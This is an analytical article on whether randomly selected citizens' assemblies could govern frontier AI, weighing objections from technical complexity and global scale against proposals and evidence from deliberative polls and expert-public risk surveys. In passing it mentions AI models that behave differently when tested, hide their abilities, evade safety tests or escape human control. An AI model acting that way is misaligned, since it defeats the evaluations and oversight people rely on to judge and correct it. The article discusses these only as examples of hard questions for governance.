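# Can citizens' assemblies govern frontier AI? The objections from technical complexity and global scale

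## The proposals for a citizens' assembly on frontier AI and the two objections

A citizens' assembly is a group of ordinary people chosen by lottery who hear evidence on a public question, discuss it with the help of facilitators and make recommendations. Governments have convened them mostly on local and national matters. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development had counted almost 600 by November 2021, according to DemocracyNext, an organisation that promotes them, on subjects from drug policy to urban planning. The best known are Ireland's assemblies on marriage equality and abortion, which led to referendums and constitutional changes. Since 2023, several political theorists and campaign groups have proposed assemblies on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Most want at least one assembly to be global.

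Selection by lot, which political scientists call sortition, usually runs in two rounds. Organisers invite a large random sample, often thousands of households, and ask those who volunteer for a few facts about themselves. They then draw the final group at random from these volunteers, using quotas to match the population on traits such as age, sex and education. Most people decline the first invitation, and the quotas correct for that only on the traits organisers measure, so the group can still differ from the population in other ways, such as having too many people who enjoy meetings.

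The members then spend several days, often over some months, learning about the subject. They read briefing papers and question specialists and advocates who disagree with one another. Most of the discussion takes place at small tables, where a facilitator keeps talkative members from dominating. At the end they draft recommendations and vote on them. What happens next depends on the body that convened them, which may have promised a referendum, a formal reply or nothing. Practitioners use the term "docking" for connecting an assembly to an official body that can act on its recommendations.

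The usual argument for choosing assembly members by lot rather than electing them is about incentives. Claudia Chwalisz of DemocracyNext argues in Denizen's *Citizen's Assemblies with Claudia Chwalisz* that, because members cannot stand again, they don't have to think about re-election or finance a campaign, and lobbyists have less to offer them.

### The complexity objection and the scale objection

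Critics who raise the complexity objection doubt that lay people can competently judge technical questions about AI risk, such as whether a new model could help somebody build a biological weapon, whether it behaves differently when it detects a test, or whether a proposed safeguard would survive a determined attack. Even specialists spend years on such questions and still disagree, while members of an assembly get a few days of briefing. Members cannot check what the experts tell them, so they have to trust whoever picked the experts, and the organisers may end up making the real decision. Leaving the facts to specialists and the values to citizens does not obviously help, because a ban on "unacceptable" catastrophic risk (the risk of mass death, lasting loss of human control or extinction) has no content until somebody estimates the risk. Siu (2025), an advocate of public deliberation,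 grants in *Let the Public Govern AI* that AI policy is often so complex, and changes so fast, that everyday views are hard to capture. Those who press the objection would leave the decisions with people who understand the systems. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, "would much rather have the current companies define reasonable boundaries" (quoted by Democracy Without Borders).

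The scale objection would stand even if every member of the assembly were an expert. Frontier AI affects billions of people, and under the all-affected principle everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. In an assembly of 100 drawn from the whole world, each member would represent about 80 million people, and a country of four million would have about a one-in-twenty chance of having a member at all. The public does not elect the members and cannot remove them. People outside the assembly also go through none of the learning that may have changed the members' minds, so they have little reason to accept the result as their own. *AI and Democratic Publics*, an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, makes a related criticism that research on AI and democracy focuses on temporary assemblies and neglects the enduring publics that shape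 collective behaviour. A national assembly can at least report to a parliament that voters can vote out, but there is no world parliament to which a global assembly could report.

### Who would sit, and with what power

In May 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, and the psychologist Gary Marcus both asked the US Congress for an agency to regulate AI. Landemore, Sorota and Tang (2023) began *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern the AI revolution* from the fact that neither had mentioned the public. Hélène Landemore is a political theorist at Yale, Andrew Sorota was then a researcher at the philanthropic initiative Schmidt Futures, and Audrey Tang was Taiwan's digital minister. They imagined a global assembly that would agree on the boundaries of AI and write a universal bill of rights to guide its development. Local assemblies would then turn these into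 policies for their own legal systems, and people who weren't selected by lottery could take part through online platforms. They modelled this combination on the European Union's Conference on the Future of Europe of 2021–22, which had four panels of 200 randomly selected citizens and a multilingual website with five million visitors.

The United Nations would commission the whole process because it is the most likely source of legitimacy at that level. Specialists in AI and in participatory democracy would design and run it with former assembly members from the global North and South. Landemore and her co-authors did not specify what legal force the bill of rights would have, which leaves unanswered the part of the scale objection that concerns authority.

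Two proposals are smaller than a global assembly. An article for Democracy Without Borders recounts that Landemore and the philosopher John Tasioulas suggested adding a citizens' assembly to the board that controls OpenAI, or replacing the appointed members with one. Such an assembly would have had direct power over OpenAI but not over its competitors. Tech Policy Press' *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* proposes a national council of 100 representative people who would serve for two years, after a three-month briefing on AI. They would select three "constitutions", documents that set out how an AI model should behave, from a pool drawn in part from the frontier labs. Three months is far more preparation than a typical assembly gets, and choosing among finished texts is easier than writing one. However, other people would decide which constitutions the council could choose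 from, and experts in government and industry would compile the council's training material.

One Project's *How to Make AI Serve the Public* proposes the most powerful of these bodies, the Global AI Assembly (GAIA). One Project was co-founded by Justin Rosenstein, who also co-founded the software company Asana. GAIA is modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which has technical staff, a link to treaties and some independence from any single government. Citizens' assemblies would decide what AI should serve, which risks are unacceptable and how to share the wealth AI creates. A separate body of experts, accountable to the assemblies, would turn those goals into enforceable standards. GAIA would also hold public shares in AI companies.

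One Project answers the complexity objection with this division of labour, in which citizens set goals and limits but do not have to design a model. If an assembly forbids systems that could escape human control, however, experts still have to decide which test result counts as a breach, and that choice may matter more than the wording of the ban. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, proposes dividing the work by time, which avoids some of this difficulty. Before any emergency, an assembly sets the bounds within which officials may act. The officials respond when something happens, and citizens can judge afterwards whether they acted legitimately. This allows a fast response, but someone must still foresee the kinds of emergency that the bounds have to cover.

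One Project wants GAIA's rules to be binding. It would rely on existing governments and institutions to enforce them, using tools that include control over advanced chips, laws such as the EU's AI Act, taxes, lawsuits and the votes attached to public shares. It argues that China need not take part because a few democratic states control the supply chain for the chips. This may be realistic about power, but it is hard to reconcile with the claim to speak for everyone, because a handful of states would choose whether to enforce humanity's rules, and against whom. One Project also cites polling by Blue Rose Research in which 66 per cent of Americans supported citizen panels that help set AI rules, a much smaller role than the one it proposes for GAIA.

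### The Citizens' Track and the UN Global Dialogue

The Citizens' Track on AI Governance has much more modest aims and targets an actual institution. Connected by Data, a non-profit that wants communities to have a say over data and AI, published five templates for global deliberation on AI in September 2024 and is now the campaign's interim secretariat. The campaign's website, Citizens' Track on AI, lists about thirty supporters, including the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Global Citizens' Assembly.

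Its target is the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a forum in which all 193 member states have a seat. The first Dialogue drew over 2,000 participants to Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026 (Hickok, Kakkar and Pielemeier, 2026, *Advancing AI Governance through Practical, Contextualized Policy Ideas*). The next will meet in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027 (United Nations, *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* page).

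The campaign launched its white paper at a side event of the Geneva meeting. The University of Sheffield's *Putting People In The Lead of AI Governance at the UN* (2026) describes three parts: engagement from the top through global institutions, engagement from below through community assemblies, and "docking points" to join them. Tim Davies of Connected by Data wrote in the campaign's submission to the UN, *Consultation Response on UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), that docking could mean a chance to shape the agenda beforehand and slots on the main programme. A transnational Civic Assembly on AI Governance would use these in future years, alongside the UN's scientific panel. Somebody would also have to track what happened to the public's contributions and report back to the contributors. For 2026, the campaign made smaller requests, such as exhibition space and live video links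 for citizens to question experts at the Dialogue.

Who takes part would depend on the format. Connected by Data's *Towards a Citizens Track on AI Governance* distinguishes short community conversations, longer and more structured community assemblies, and formal citizens' assemblies, each with different requirements for recruitment and facilitation. The lighter formats can reach people whom a single assembly of 100 would miss, but they give up some of the control over who takes part and what they learn. An assembly needs that control to claim that its conclusions are representative and informed.

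A case book published with the white paper covers over 80 participatory processes on AI from the past five years, with more than 200,000 participants from over 95 countries. This is good evidence that people will take part when asked, but it doesn't show whether any government or company acted differently as a result. In *A Citizens Track on AI Governance*, Davies asks political leaders to create the docking points and funders to pay for both the local assemblies and the institutions that would link them. In September 2026 the campaign was still holding workshops to design a toolkit for community assemblies. Even a complete Citizens' Track would have no binding force, since it would dock with a forum for discussion, but it could present citizens' conclusions to governments and make those conclusions a little harder to ignore.

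### Landemore's three tiers

In *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, Landemore still prefers a worldwide process of in-person meetings that ends in a global assembly. But by August 2026 she had come to doubt that there was time to start with it, since powerful AI may arrive before the process could finish. She would instead begin with the fastest methods and replace them piece by piece with better ones.

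The first tier is a consultation run through the AI models. OpenAI reported 900 million weekly users of ChatGPT in February 2026, and Google and Meta each report around a billion monthly users for their assistants. The companies would ask all of these users, at about the same time, what they want the technology to do, what it should never do, and who should govern it. Models would condense the answers into a draft global constitution for AI within months. The results could also be reported by region, so that a global average would not hide a Western concern with privacy or an emphasis on development and data sovereignty in Africa and India.

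The second tier would be a global online deliberation, facilitated by AI systems, in which participants would test the first draft and correct or replace its recommendations and the reasons given for them. The third tier would consist of local and national citizens' assemblies in every country, with referendums where possible. Their results would go to a concluding global assembly, which could ratify, amend or supersede the earlier texts. The UN would be its natural convener. Landemore cites Meta's Community Forums, and an experiment in which Anthropic took principles for a model from about 1,000 Americans, as signs that the faster tiers can work.

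The finished constitution would have the same kind of force as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. No court could enforce it, but governments and campaigners would invoke it, and those who violated it would damage their reputations. Landemore adds more concrete penalties for states and companies that stay out, including exclusion from joint safety research and from favourable deals on chips. A coalition would have to be willing to impose these penalties, and the constitution is supposed to help that coalition form.

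She concedes that chatbot users are not a fair sample of humanity, so the first draft would have limited legitimacy. She replies that men wrote most early democratic constitutions without women, and later generations corrected the exclusion without voiding the texts. The comparison shows that a flawed beginning can be repaired, but also that the repair can take a long time, which is a difficulty for a plan whose whole rationale is that time is short.

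A second weakness is that the models writing the summaries may have skewed values of their own. Landemore cites an investigation by *The Economist* that compared 25 frontier models with answers to the World Values Survey from 88 countries. The models' apparent values were often more extreme than the average respondent's, in some cases more secular or individualist than those of any society, and the models tended to narrow the range of moral views. Regional results would help only partly, because a model with the same leanings would summarise each region. The better safeguard is the second tier, where people can say that the summary misrepresents their views.

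Another objection is that the labs would control the process. If a single model wrote the draft, both the draft and its justification would come from a company with a stake in the result, and outsiders could not see how millions of answers became one text. Landemore would have several models work in dialogue, leaving a record of their disagreements, and have researchers examine the models with interpretability tools. She admits that a few labs would still own all the models. Here she again relies on the later tiers, with the UN guaranteeing that the companies that begin the process do not end up owning it. Almost all her replies therefore depend on the slower stages taking place. If AI advances as fast as she fears, the world may get only the first tier, which has the weakest claim to speak for it. Landemore accepts this and thinks an imperfect draft is better than none. A sceptic could answer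 that a draft written in humanity's name by the labs' own products might make it easier for the labs to carry on as before.

### The stag hunt and the trusted witness

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for slowing the pace at which AI models improve and promised independent evaluators employee-like access to the company's systems. Sam Altman of OpenAI made the same promise within hours. Landemore and Tang (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, argue that the race would go on even if all the chief executives agreed to slow down, because the labs compete within a larger contest between the United States and China. The fear that China will win is the main American argument against binding rules, so ending that contest would remove the labs' best excuse for racing each other.

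Landemore and Tang think that both races are closer to a stag hunt than to a prisoner's dilemma, which is how many people describe such races. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the others do. In a stag hunt, named after a parable by Jean-Jacques Rousseau, hunters can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts. If one leaves to catch a hare, a small but certain meal, the stag escapes. Every hunter would rather have a share of the stag, and goes after the hare only if he stops trusting the others to stay. Here the stag is development slow enough to make AI safe, and the hare is the lead that one lab or country can gain by racing on.

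A little doubt can be enough to start the race, as an invented example shows. Suppose that a shared slowdown is worth 3 to each of two rivals, racing is worth 2 whatever the other does, and slowing down alone is worth 0. A player who gives the rival a probability *p* of slowing down expects 3*p* from slowing down and 2 from racing, and so slows down only if *p* is above two-thirds. With four rivals who decide independently, all of whom must slow down, the player would need to trust each of them at a little over 90 per cent. Reliable assurance can change the outcome here. But if racing against a rival who slows down were worth 4, the game would be a prisoner's dilemma, and the player would race even if it trusted the rival to slow down.

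The argument therefore depends on how dangerous the players think the race is and how much they think a lead is worth. Landemore and Tang value a shared slowdown above a temporary lead because the lead might ruin everyone, including the leader. A government that thinks the danger is small and the lead decisive would prefer the lead, so it is playing the other game.

Landemore and Tang say that assurance for those in a stag hunt requires verification and a witness credible to all parties. The evaluators whom Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit could supply some of the verification. But the labs engage these evaluators and set the risk thresholds they apply, so the evaluators' word will not reassure a rival lab, let alone a rival government. Landemore and Tang propose a citizens' assembly because it could represent humanity's diversity and be independent of the labs and national governments.

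Independence seems the more important of the two for a witness. Beijing has little reason to believe an evaluator hired by an American company, whereas a lottery at least selects people with no career in the industry and no seat to defend. Yet a witness also has to see what happened, and a hundred lay people cannot tell from a lab's records whether it has kept to an agreed pace. They would need inspectors, and a suspicious government would ask who chose them. An assembly could set the thresholds and appoint the inspectors itself, which would meet the complaint about the labs' own evaluators, but the complexity objection would then apply in full. Independence from governments is also harder to secure, because members must go home and live under one. A witness to an agreement on pace would also need China's cooperation, which GAIA does not, since the Chinese government would have to permit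 the lottery or at least trust the people selected.

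## How lay people have handled technical questions

### The case for rule by the knowledgeable

The complexity objection is a version of an old argument against democracy, which the political scientist Robert Dahl called the case for guardianship in *Democracy and Its Critics* (1989). Guardianship means rule by a minority whose knowledge and virtue make them fit to govern. Its defenders argue that passengers don't vote on how to land a plane, so the public shouldn't vote on technical decisions that could kill far more people. Dahl took this argument most seriously in *Controlling Nuclear Weapons* (1985), where he argued that Americans had in effect already left decisions about nuclear weapons to guardians.

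Dahl argued that technical knowledge does not settle decisions about nuclear weapons. A physicist can say what a warhead would do to a city, but whether a country should accept some risk of war to deter an enemy is partly a moral question, and a physics degree does not make anyone better at answering it. Dahl also thought ordinary voters were not well enough informed, so he suggested a "minipopulus" of about a thousand citizens, chosen by lot, who would study a single issue for perhaps a year.

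In *Against Democracy* (2016), the philosopher Jason Brennan points out that one vote almost never changes an election, so a voter who spends weeks studying policy gets almost nothing for the effort. Most voters therefore sensibly stay ignorant. Brennan compares them to a jury that ignores the evidence, and argues that people have a right not to live under high-stakes decisions made incompetently. He would consider "epistocracy", in which political power depends partly on knowledge, for example by giving extra votes to people who pass a test.

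An assembly escapes part of this criticism. A member with one vote in a hundred has reason to make some effort, and the organisers supply the reading and often pay for members' time. But a member who tries hard can still fail to understand, and Brennan also reads the psychological research as showing that political discussion often makes people more partisan. *Democratizing AI Governance* (Ter-Minassian, 2025) presents a further argument from the French philosopher of science Étienne Klein, who holds that scientific truth comes from testing and not from agreement, so experts must carry more weight than others. Klein's argument is plainly right about whether a model can evade a safety test, but it does not apply to the question of how much risk to accept.

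### Whether diversity can replace expertise

Landemore gave the best-known reply in *Democratic Reason* (2013). She argued that a large and varied group can make better decisions than a small group of cleverer people, and drew on a theorem that Lu Hong and Scott Page published in 2004. In their model, every possible solution to a problem has a value, and each person has a method that either improves a given solution or leaves it alone. When one person gets stuck, another takes over, until nobody can improve the solution. Under certain conditions, a group drawn at random from a large pool will almost certainly beat a group of the same size made up of the pool's best individual performers.

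For example, suppose a safeguard has four possible designs, worth 1, 2, 3 and 4. An expert can turn design 1 or 2 into design 3 but cannot improve design 3, so averages 3.25 over the four starting points. Ana can turn 1 into 2 and 3 into 4, for an average of 3. Ben can only turn 2 into 3, for an average of 2.75. Two experts with the same training still get stuck at 3, but Ana and Ben together always reach 4 because each can carry on from where the other stops.

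The theorem needs several assumptions. The problem must be too hard for any one person to solve from every starting point. Everybody must share one standard of what counts as better and apply it correctly, so that nobody makes a solution worse. Each solution short of the best must be one that somebody in the pool can improve. The pool must be large, and the groups drawn from it must not be too small.

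The mathematician Abigail Thompson argued in 2014 that the result follows almost entirely from these assumptions. They guarantee that the pool contains everyone needed to find the best solution, and the "best" group loses only because it fills up with copies of one person. In the example, the expert and Ana would also reach 4 every time, so the result supports mixing experts with other people, or with different experts, at least as well as it supports a lottery. Other critics, including Brennan, doubt that the model describes politics at all, because people in politics disagree about what counts as an improvement.

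In the case of frontier AI, the relay stops if the members cannot tell whether a new test catches deceptive models more reliably than the old one. A hundred people drawn by lot may also include nobody who could improve a bad test. But a varied group probably does know things that engineers don't about how an AI system would treat somebody claiming a benefit. The theorem therefore gives a reason to consult lay people on some questions about AI, but very little reason to consult them on others.

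### Four tasks

The Effective Altruism Forum post discussed above divides AI governance into four tasks. Two are emergency response and the review that follows it. The third falls to a citizens' assembly, which would state society's values and how much risk society will bear in pursuing them. This is a moral judgement, and there is time to make it slowly. The fourth falls to experts, who would diagnose technical incidents because that work is urgent and specialised, and because giving a large group the details of a dangerous flaw could be dangerous.

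*Toward Representative AI Governance* (Rose, 2026) proposes a simpler split between public values and expert implementation, much like One Project's. Rose formerly worked on public consultations at Meta. The longer list is more useful because it covers what happens in an emergency and who checks the experts later. The review is its weak point, because citizens judging whether a regulator acted reasonably need to know what the regulator could have known at the time, and they depend on the experts' diagnosis for that. Lay juries in medical cases face the same difficulty, which courts manage by letting each side call its own experts.

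### What participants learned

Most of the controlled evidence on lay deliberation comes from deliberative polls, which the political scientist James Fishkin developed in the 1980s. Organisers survey a random sample of people, give them balanced briefing papers, have them discuss the issue in small groups and question competing experts, and then survey them again. A control group answers both surveys without deliberating, which shows how much answers would have changed anyway. *DeliberationBench* (2026) cites earlier research in which participants became measurably more knowledgeable.

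The largest such polls on AI are the Community Forums that Meta runs with Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab. In October 2023, 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States spent a weekend discussing online how chatbots should behave, and another 1,108 served as controls. They attended up to four small-group sessions, according to *Beyond Polarization* (2026). Chang, Ciesla and colleagues (2024), in *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis*, reported the answers to five factual questions before and after. On three of them, the percentage of participants who answered correctly changed as follows:

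| Question | Brazil | Germany | Spain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What it means when a chatbot "hallucinates" | 25.3 to 32.7 | 39.5 to 60.0 | 29.1 to 45.5 | 34.0 to 49.6 |
| Which definition of how chatbots work is accurate | 38.2 to 36.5 | 43.9 to 49.4 | 40.5 to 46.8 | 29.5 to 37.3 |
| What kind of data language models train on | 22.9 to 27.3 | 27.7 to 41.3 | 12.9 to 21.2 | 19.5 to 24.4 |

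Scores on the other two questions, about the uses and challenges of chatbots, rose by 3 to 13 points. People learned something, but the final scores were still low given that the briefing papers contained all the answers. After the weekend, in every country, fewer than half the participants could pick out an accurate definition of how a chatbot works. Chang and colleagues published these scores for the participants only, so some of the gain may come from seeing the questions twice.

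*Knowledge and support for AI in the public sector* (Arnesen, Broderstad and colleagues, 2024) reports a Norwegian poll on whether the state should use AI to decide where refugees settle, which people on sick leave to call to a meeting about returning to work, and which prisoners to parole. In June and September 2022, 118 people deliberated at one of two events and 89 served as controls. The supplement, *Knowledge and Support for Artificial Intelligence in the Public Sector* (2024), shows that participants' ratings of their own knowledge of AI rose by about 0.4 points on a five-point scale, while the controls' ratings hardly moved. The poll did not test what people knew. Relative to the controls, participants' support for each of the three uses rose by 0.85 to 1 point on a seven-point scale.

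These participants were not fully representative of the general public. The organisers drew a random sample of 24,001 people, and 207 of them took part, including the control group. Sixty-one per cent had higher education, compared with 36 per cent of those who did not take part. A less educated group might have learned less, or it might have learned more because it knew less at the start.

Both studies support the modest claim that ordinary people pick up some of the basics of AI in a day or two, but not the claim that they could follow a dispute between specialists over whether a model is hiding its abilities. A weekend fell far short of producing that kind of understanding, though a year of study, as Dahl imagined, might produce it.

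### The reasons they gave

People can reason well about a technical choice without mastering the technology, if someone gives them the relevant facts. The clearest example is a pair of British citizens' juries, which Sabine van der Veer and colleagues described in 2021. Pop Stefanija and Heyman (2026), in *Deliberating the algorithmic future*, count them among the few deliberative processes on AI up to that point. Each jury had 18 members and met for five days. The jurors compared three AI systems, some more accurate and some easier to explain, in two medical settings, in recruitment and in criminal justice.

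The jurors preferred accuracy in medicine, but in the other settings they valued an explanation at least as much. They argued that a mistaken diagnosis can do grave harm, whereas a rejected job applicant who knows the reason can do better next time. They also argued that people can find and correct a system's biases more easily when they can see how it works. The jurors were applying reasons to each case, since a group that simply favoured transparency would have voted the same way in every setting. But the organisers had fixed each system's accuracy in advance, so no juror had to work out whether a system was as accurate as its makers said.

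The 2023 Community Forum shows something similar on a larger scale. Participants rated 36 proposals in each of the four countries, giving 144 possible changes of opinion. In 30 of these, participants shifted significantly more than the controls did, compared with about seven expected by chance. In Brazil, Spain and the United States, support fell for letting chatbots use past conversations without telling the user, but rose for letting them do so when the user knew and could delete the history. This distinction is sensible, and people could draw it from their own experience.

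On most proposals, however, deliberation made no detectable difference. The comparison is also flawed because only 39 per cent of the people invited to deliberate turned up and finished, compared with 74 per cent of the controls. The deliberators may therefore have been more interested in the subject from the start.

Participants in later forums gave similarly conditional answers. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* describes a November 2025 forum in which 503 people in India and the United States discussed AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on a user's behalf. Six companies helped organise it. The participants were happy to give agents low-risk tasks and wary of giving them medical or financial ones, but became more open to those if the user had to approve the final action. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026) adds that they consistently wanted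 to know when they were dealing with an agent.

Anthropic's 2023 experiment, which Landemore cites, was an earlier and more limited kind of consultation. Participants proposed principles online and voted on one another's suggestions, and the company trained a small model on the result. The experiment showed that public preferences could shape a model's training. But the participants had no briefing or discussion, so it provides little evidence of what they would have concluded after either.

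### From opinions to policy

Citizens' assemblies are a harder test than deliberative polls because participants have to write their own proposals rather than rate other people's. Belgium held an assembly on AI in early 2024, during its presidency of the Council of the European Union. Sixty residents selected by lot met over three weekends to say what role AI should have in the EU. They produced a statement of priorities for policymakers, the sort of output citizens would produce under the four-task division, and left the technical rules to others.

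The 2026 assembly in Snohomish County, in the US state of Washington, went into more detail on the narrow question of how the county government should use AI. The organisers mailed 15,000 letters to random addresses but did not set up a control group. The National Civic League's *Snohomish County Civic Assembly on AI* says that 40 residents began work in May, and New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI* also gives 40, but KNKX's *Snohomish County looks to its residents for AI policy* (2026) reports 29. If both figures are right, about a quarter of the members dropped out. Members met for three weekends, or around 40 hours, according to Mehr Demokratie's *Civic Assembly develops AI guidelines for local government*.

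The members approved 35 recommendations, each with at least 80 per cent of the vote. They recommended, for example, that county staff disclose when they use AI to answer a resident's email, and that a human always make the final decision. Some members changed their minds during the assembly. One who had arrived hoping to stop everything came to see that AI was useful for translation, and a software engineer began to give more weight to social effects. An AI entrepreneur who spoke to the assembly told Mehr Demokratie that the members asked whether a system could be "wrong specifically, not just wrong in the aggregate". The distinction matters because a system with a low average error rate can still fail one group of people nearly every time.

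The assembly also had trouble turning values into numbers. One group proposed that the county should stop using any AI system if an audit found an error rate above 15 per cent. Others wanted 5 per cent. Neither figure means much without specifying which errors count, since a wrong word in a meeting transcript is far less serious than a wrong priority for an emergency call. Deciding which errors count would have required the members to go through the county's systems one at a time. Instead, they recommended an oversight board of technical experts, residents and county employees, which would classify each system by risk and decide how to audit it. The members had independently arrived at something close to the division of labour that One Project and Rose propose.

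The best-known test of whether citizens can draft detailed policy on a technical subject is France's Citizens' Convention on Climate. In 2019 it brought together 150 people chosen by lot to propose ways to cut greenhouse gas emissions by at least 40 per cent from their 1990 level by 2030, in a spirit of social justice. Over seven sessions, with help from legal and technical experts, they wrote 149 proposals on transport, housing, food, consumption and work. Ter-Minassian recounts that President Emmanuel Macron had promised to pass these on "without a filter", but that the government then weakened several of the main ones in its 2021 climate law.

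The convention's lay members wrote specific measures, not just vague wishes, on a subject full of engineering and economics. This does not show that the measures would have met the target, which would have to be estimated with emissions models. Nobody can judge the package by its effects either, because most of it never became law in its original form.

### Whether the judgements were sound

Learning and giving reasons are easier to observe than good judgement, and none of these studies had an independent standard for assessing participants' conclusions. The Norwegian participants became more willing to let an algorithm advise on parole, but whether that was wise depends on how well the algorithm works. Expert committees' conclusions are not assessed against such a standard either, so this gap in the evidence is not unique to lay people. Still, the complexity objection is about whether lay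 people can judge technical questions well, and higher quiz scores are not evidence that they can.

A sceptic may also suspect that the organisers persuade the participants. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2026) published a table of forums held in nine countries between 2023 and 2025, and participants viewed AI's effect on their lives more favourably after every one. In the United States in 2025, the share with a positive view rose from 38 to 47 per cent. Meta, which sells AI products, sponsored the forums. An advisory committee vetted the briefing papers, and people may have lost some unfounded fears. But the table gives no figures for the control groups, and it cannot show whether the information itself or the way it was emphasised changed people's views. Participants did not accept everything they were shown. In the 2025 forum, which was about AI glasses, opposition to glasses that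 decide automatically when to record rose from 55 to 73 per cent.

The choice of question may matter more than the briefing. Pop Stefanija and Heyman, who convened about 20 Brussels residents to discuss an imaginary AI system that would ration electricity during shortages, concluded that the format had allowed people without expertise to be heard but had narrowed the problem. They also concluded that its results risked being as generic as the expert guidelines it was meant to improve on. In Snohomish, some members complained that facilitators kept steering them away from the environmental impact of data centres. They wrote their own recommendations on the subject in their spare time, and the facilitators eventually agreed to add these to the report as an appendix. In France, members sometimes felt that the experts were steering them, a complaint that also arose at the Global Assembly of 2021.

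Balanced panels and open agendas reduce this influence but cannot remove it, since somebody still has to decide which dissenting experts are reasonable and which are cranks. That choice would be unusually contentious on AI risk because respected specialists disagree widely about the danger.

### Catastrophic risk

None of the processes described here asked lay people to judge catastrophic risk from frontier AI or the loss of human control over it. The Community Forum on AI glasses came closest because its briefing papers defined frontier AI, but the proposals about the glasses concerned matters such as recording and privacy. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*, an October 2025 poll, dealt with a Colorado law on algorithms that make decisions about people in areas such as housing and health care. Participants in Snohomish considered one county's software.

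The case with stakes closest to those of frontier AI is from nuclear power. In 2017 the South Korean government asked a panel of citizens whether to finish two half-built reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) describes surveys of the members before they received any information, after they had studied the arguments, and after a final three-day session. Of the 471 members who completed the process, 59.5 per cent voted to resume construction, and the government did so. A majority also wanted the country to rely less on nuclear power in future. Lay people can evidently decide about a technology that could cause a disaster, and can treat whether to finish two reactors as a separate question from the direction of energy policy.

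In the same paper, language models simulated the panel members using the members' real survey records. The models reproduced neither the members' initial opinions nor how those opinions changed, so for now simulation does not seem to be a substitute for holding an assembly.

The Korean panel could draw on decades of reactor operation, from which engineers can estimate the chance of an accident, even if they argue about the result. Nobody has such a history for an AI system that escapes human control. Members of an assembly on frontier AI would have to weigh arguments about something that has never happened, made by experts who cannot point to a record of being right. They might do it badly, but the experts' own advantage is also smallest here, because much of what they offer is judgement under uncertainty and not established fact. An assembly could test how much its conclusions depend on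 the choice of experts by giving two groups the same concrete question but different expert panels. The question might be what evidence a developer should have to show before it releases a model that can do AI research unaided. If the groups reached opposite conclusions, the choice of experts would be the most likely explanation.

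## Where experts and the public disagree about catastrophic risk

Experts disagree enormously about catastrophic risk from AI. They also differ from the public, though not always in the direction people assume.

### The same questions for both groups

*How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) offers the best direct comparison. It reports two Pew Research Center surveys, one of 5,410 US adults in August 2024 and one of 1,013 AI experts between August and October 2024. Pew recruited the adults by random sampling of home addresses, and drew the experts from US-based authors and presenters at 21 AI conferences. Nobody knows the make-up of the whole profession, so Pew could not weight the experts' answers to match it.

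Pew asked both groups how likely it was that AI would "cause major harm to humans" over the next 20 years. Pew Research Center (2025) published the full answers, in per cent:

| Answer | Public | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Extremely likely | 15 | 6 |
| Very likely | 20 | 14 |
| Somewhat likely | 32 | 30 |
| Not too likely | 15 | 38 |
| Not at all likely | 3 | 8 |
| Not sure | 14 | 4 |

Adding the first two rows, as summaries usually do, gives 35 per cent of the public against 20 per cent of experts. The split among experts is as striking as this gap. Half thought major harm at least somewhat likely and 46 per cent thought it unlikely, so an organiser could fill a witness list from either side. Pew also left "major harm" undefined, so one person may have been thinking of mass unemployment and another of extinction.

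The public was gloomier in general, with 51 per cent of adults more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, compared with 15 per cent of experts. But people can evidently want stricter rules without being especially frightened, since 56 per cent of experts, nearly the same share as the public's 58 per cent, worried more that the government would regulate AI too little than too much.

Experts' views also varied by gender and sector. Among the men, 63 per cent expected AI to be good for the country, compared with 36 per cent of the women. Sixty per cent of those at universities had little or no confidence that US companies would develop AI responsibly, compared with 39 per cent of those in business. The two sectors were fairly close on AI's overall effect, however, which 63 per cent of company experts and 55 per cent of academics expected to be positive, according to Pew Research Center's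 *Public and expert predictions for AI's next 20 years*.

### Forecasts in numbers

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, asks for probabilities because "very likely" may mean 60 per cent to one person and 95 per cent to another. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes its monthly surveys of computer scientists, economists and technologists, which began with 339 experts. Members of the public also answer, as do "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate predictions.

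Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts, superforecasters and the public how likely AI was to cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The median expert said 62 per cent, the median superforecaster 70 per cent and the public 35 per cent, according to the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*.

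On this question, the public was less worried than the experts. The two 35% figures are unrelated, since Pew's is a share of people and the institute's is a probability. The experts were a different set of people, answering almost two years later, and the threshold for harm was low. Forecasters were most often thinking of AI errors in critical infrastructure and cyberattacks. Someone who imagines a robot uprising when asked about harm from AI may well give a lower probability than someone who imagines a bad software update at a power company.

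The institute also asked about a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity, now over 800 million people, within five years. The answers depended heavily on how fast AI improves before 2030. In the slow scenario AI is only a capable assistant, and in the rapid one it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

| Median expert's probability of an AI-related catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
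|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), experts put catastrophic risk at 0.3 per cent by 2030 and 2 per cent by 2050 when no scenario was specified.

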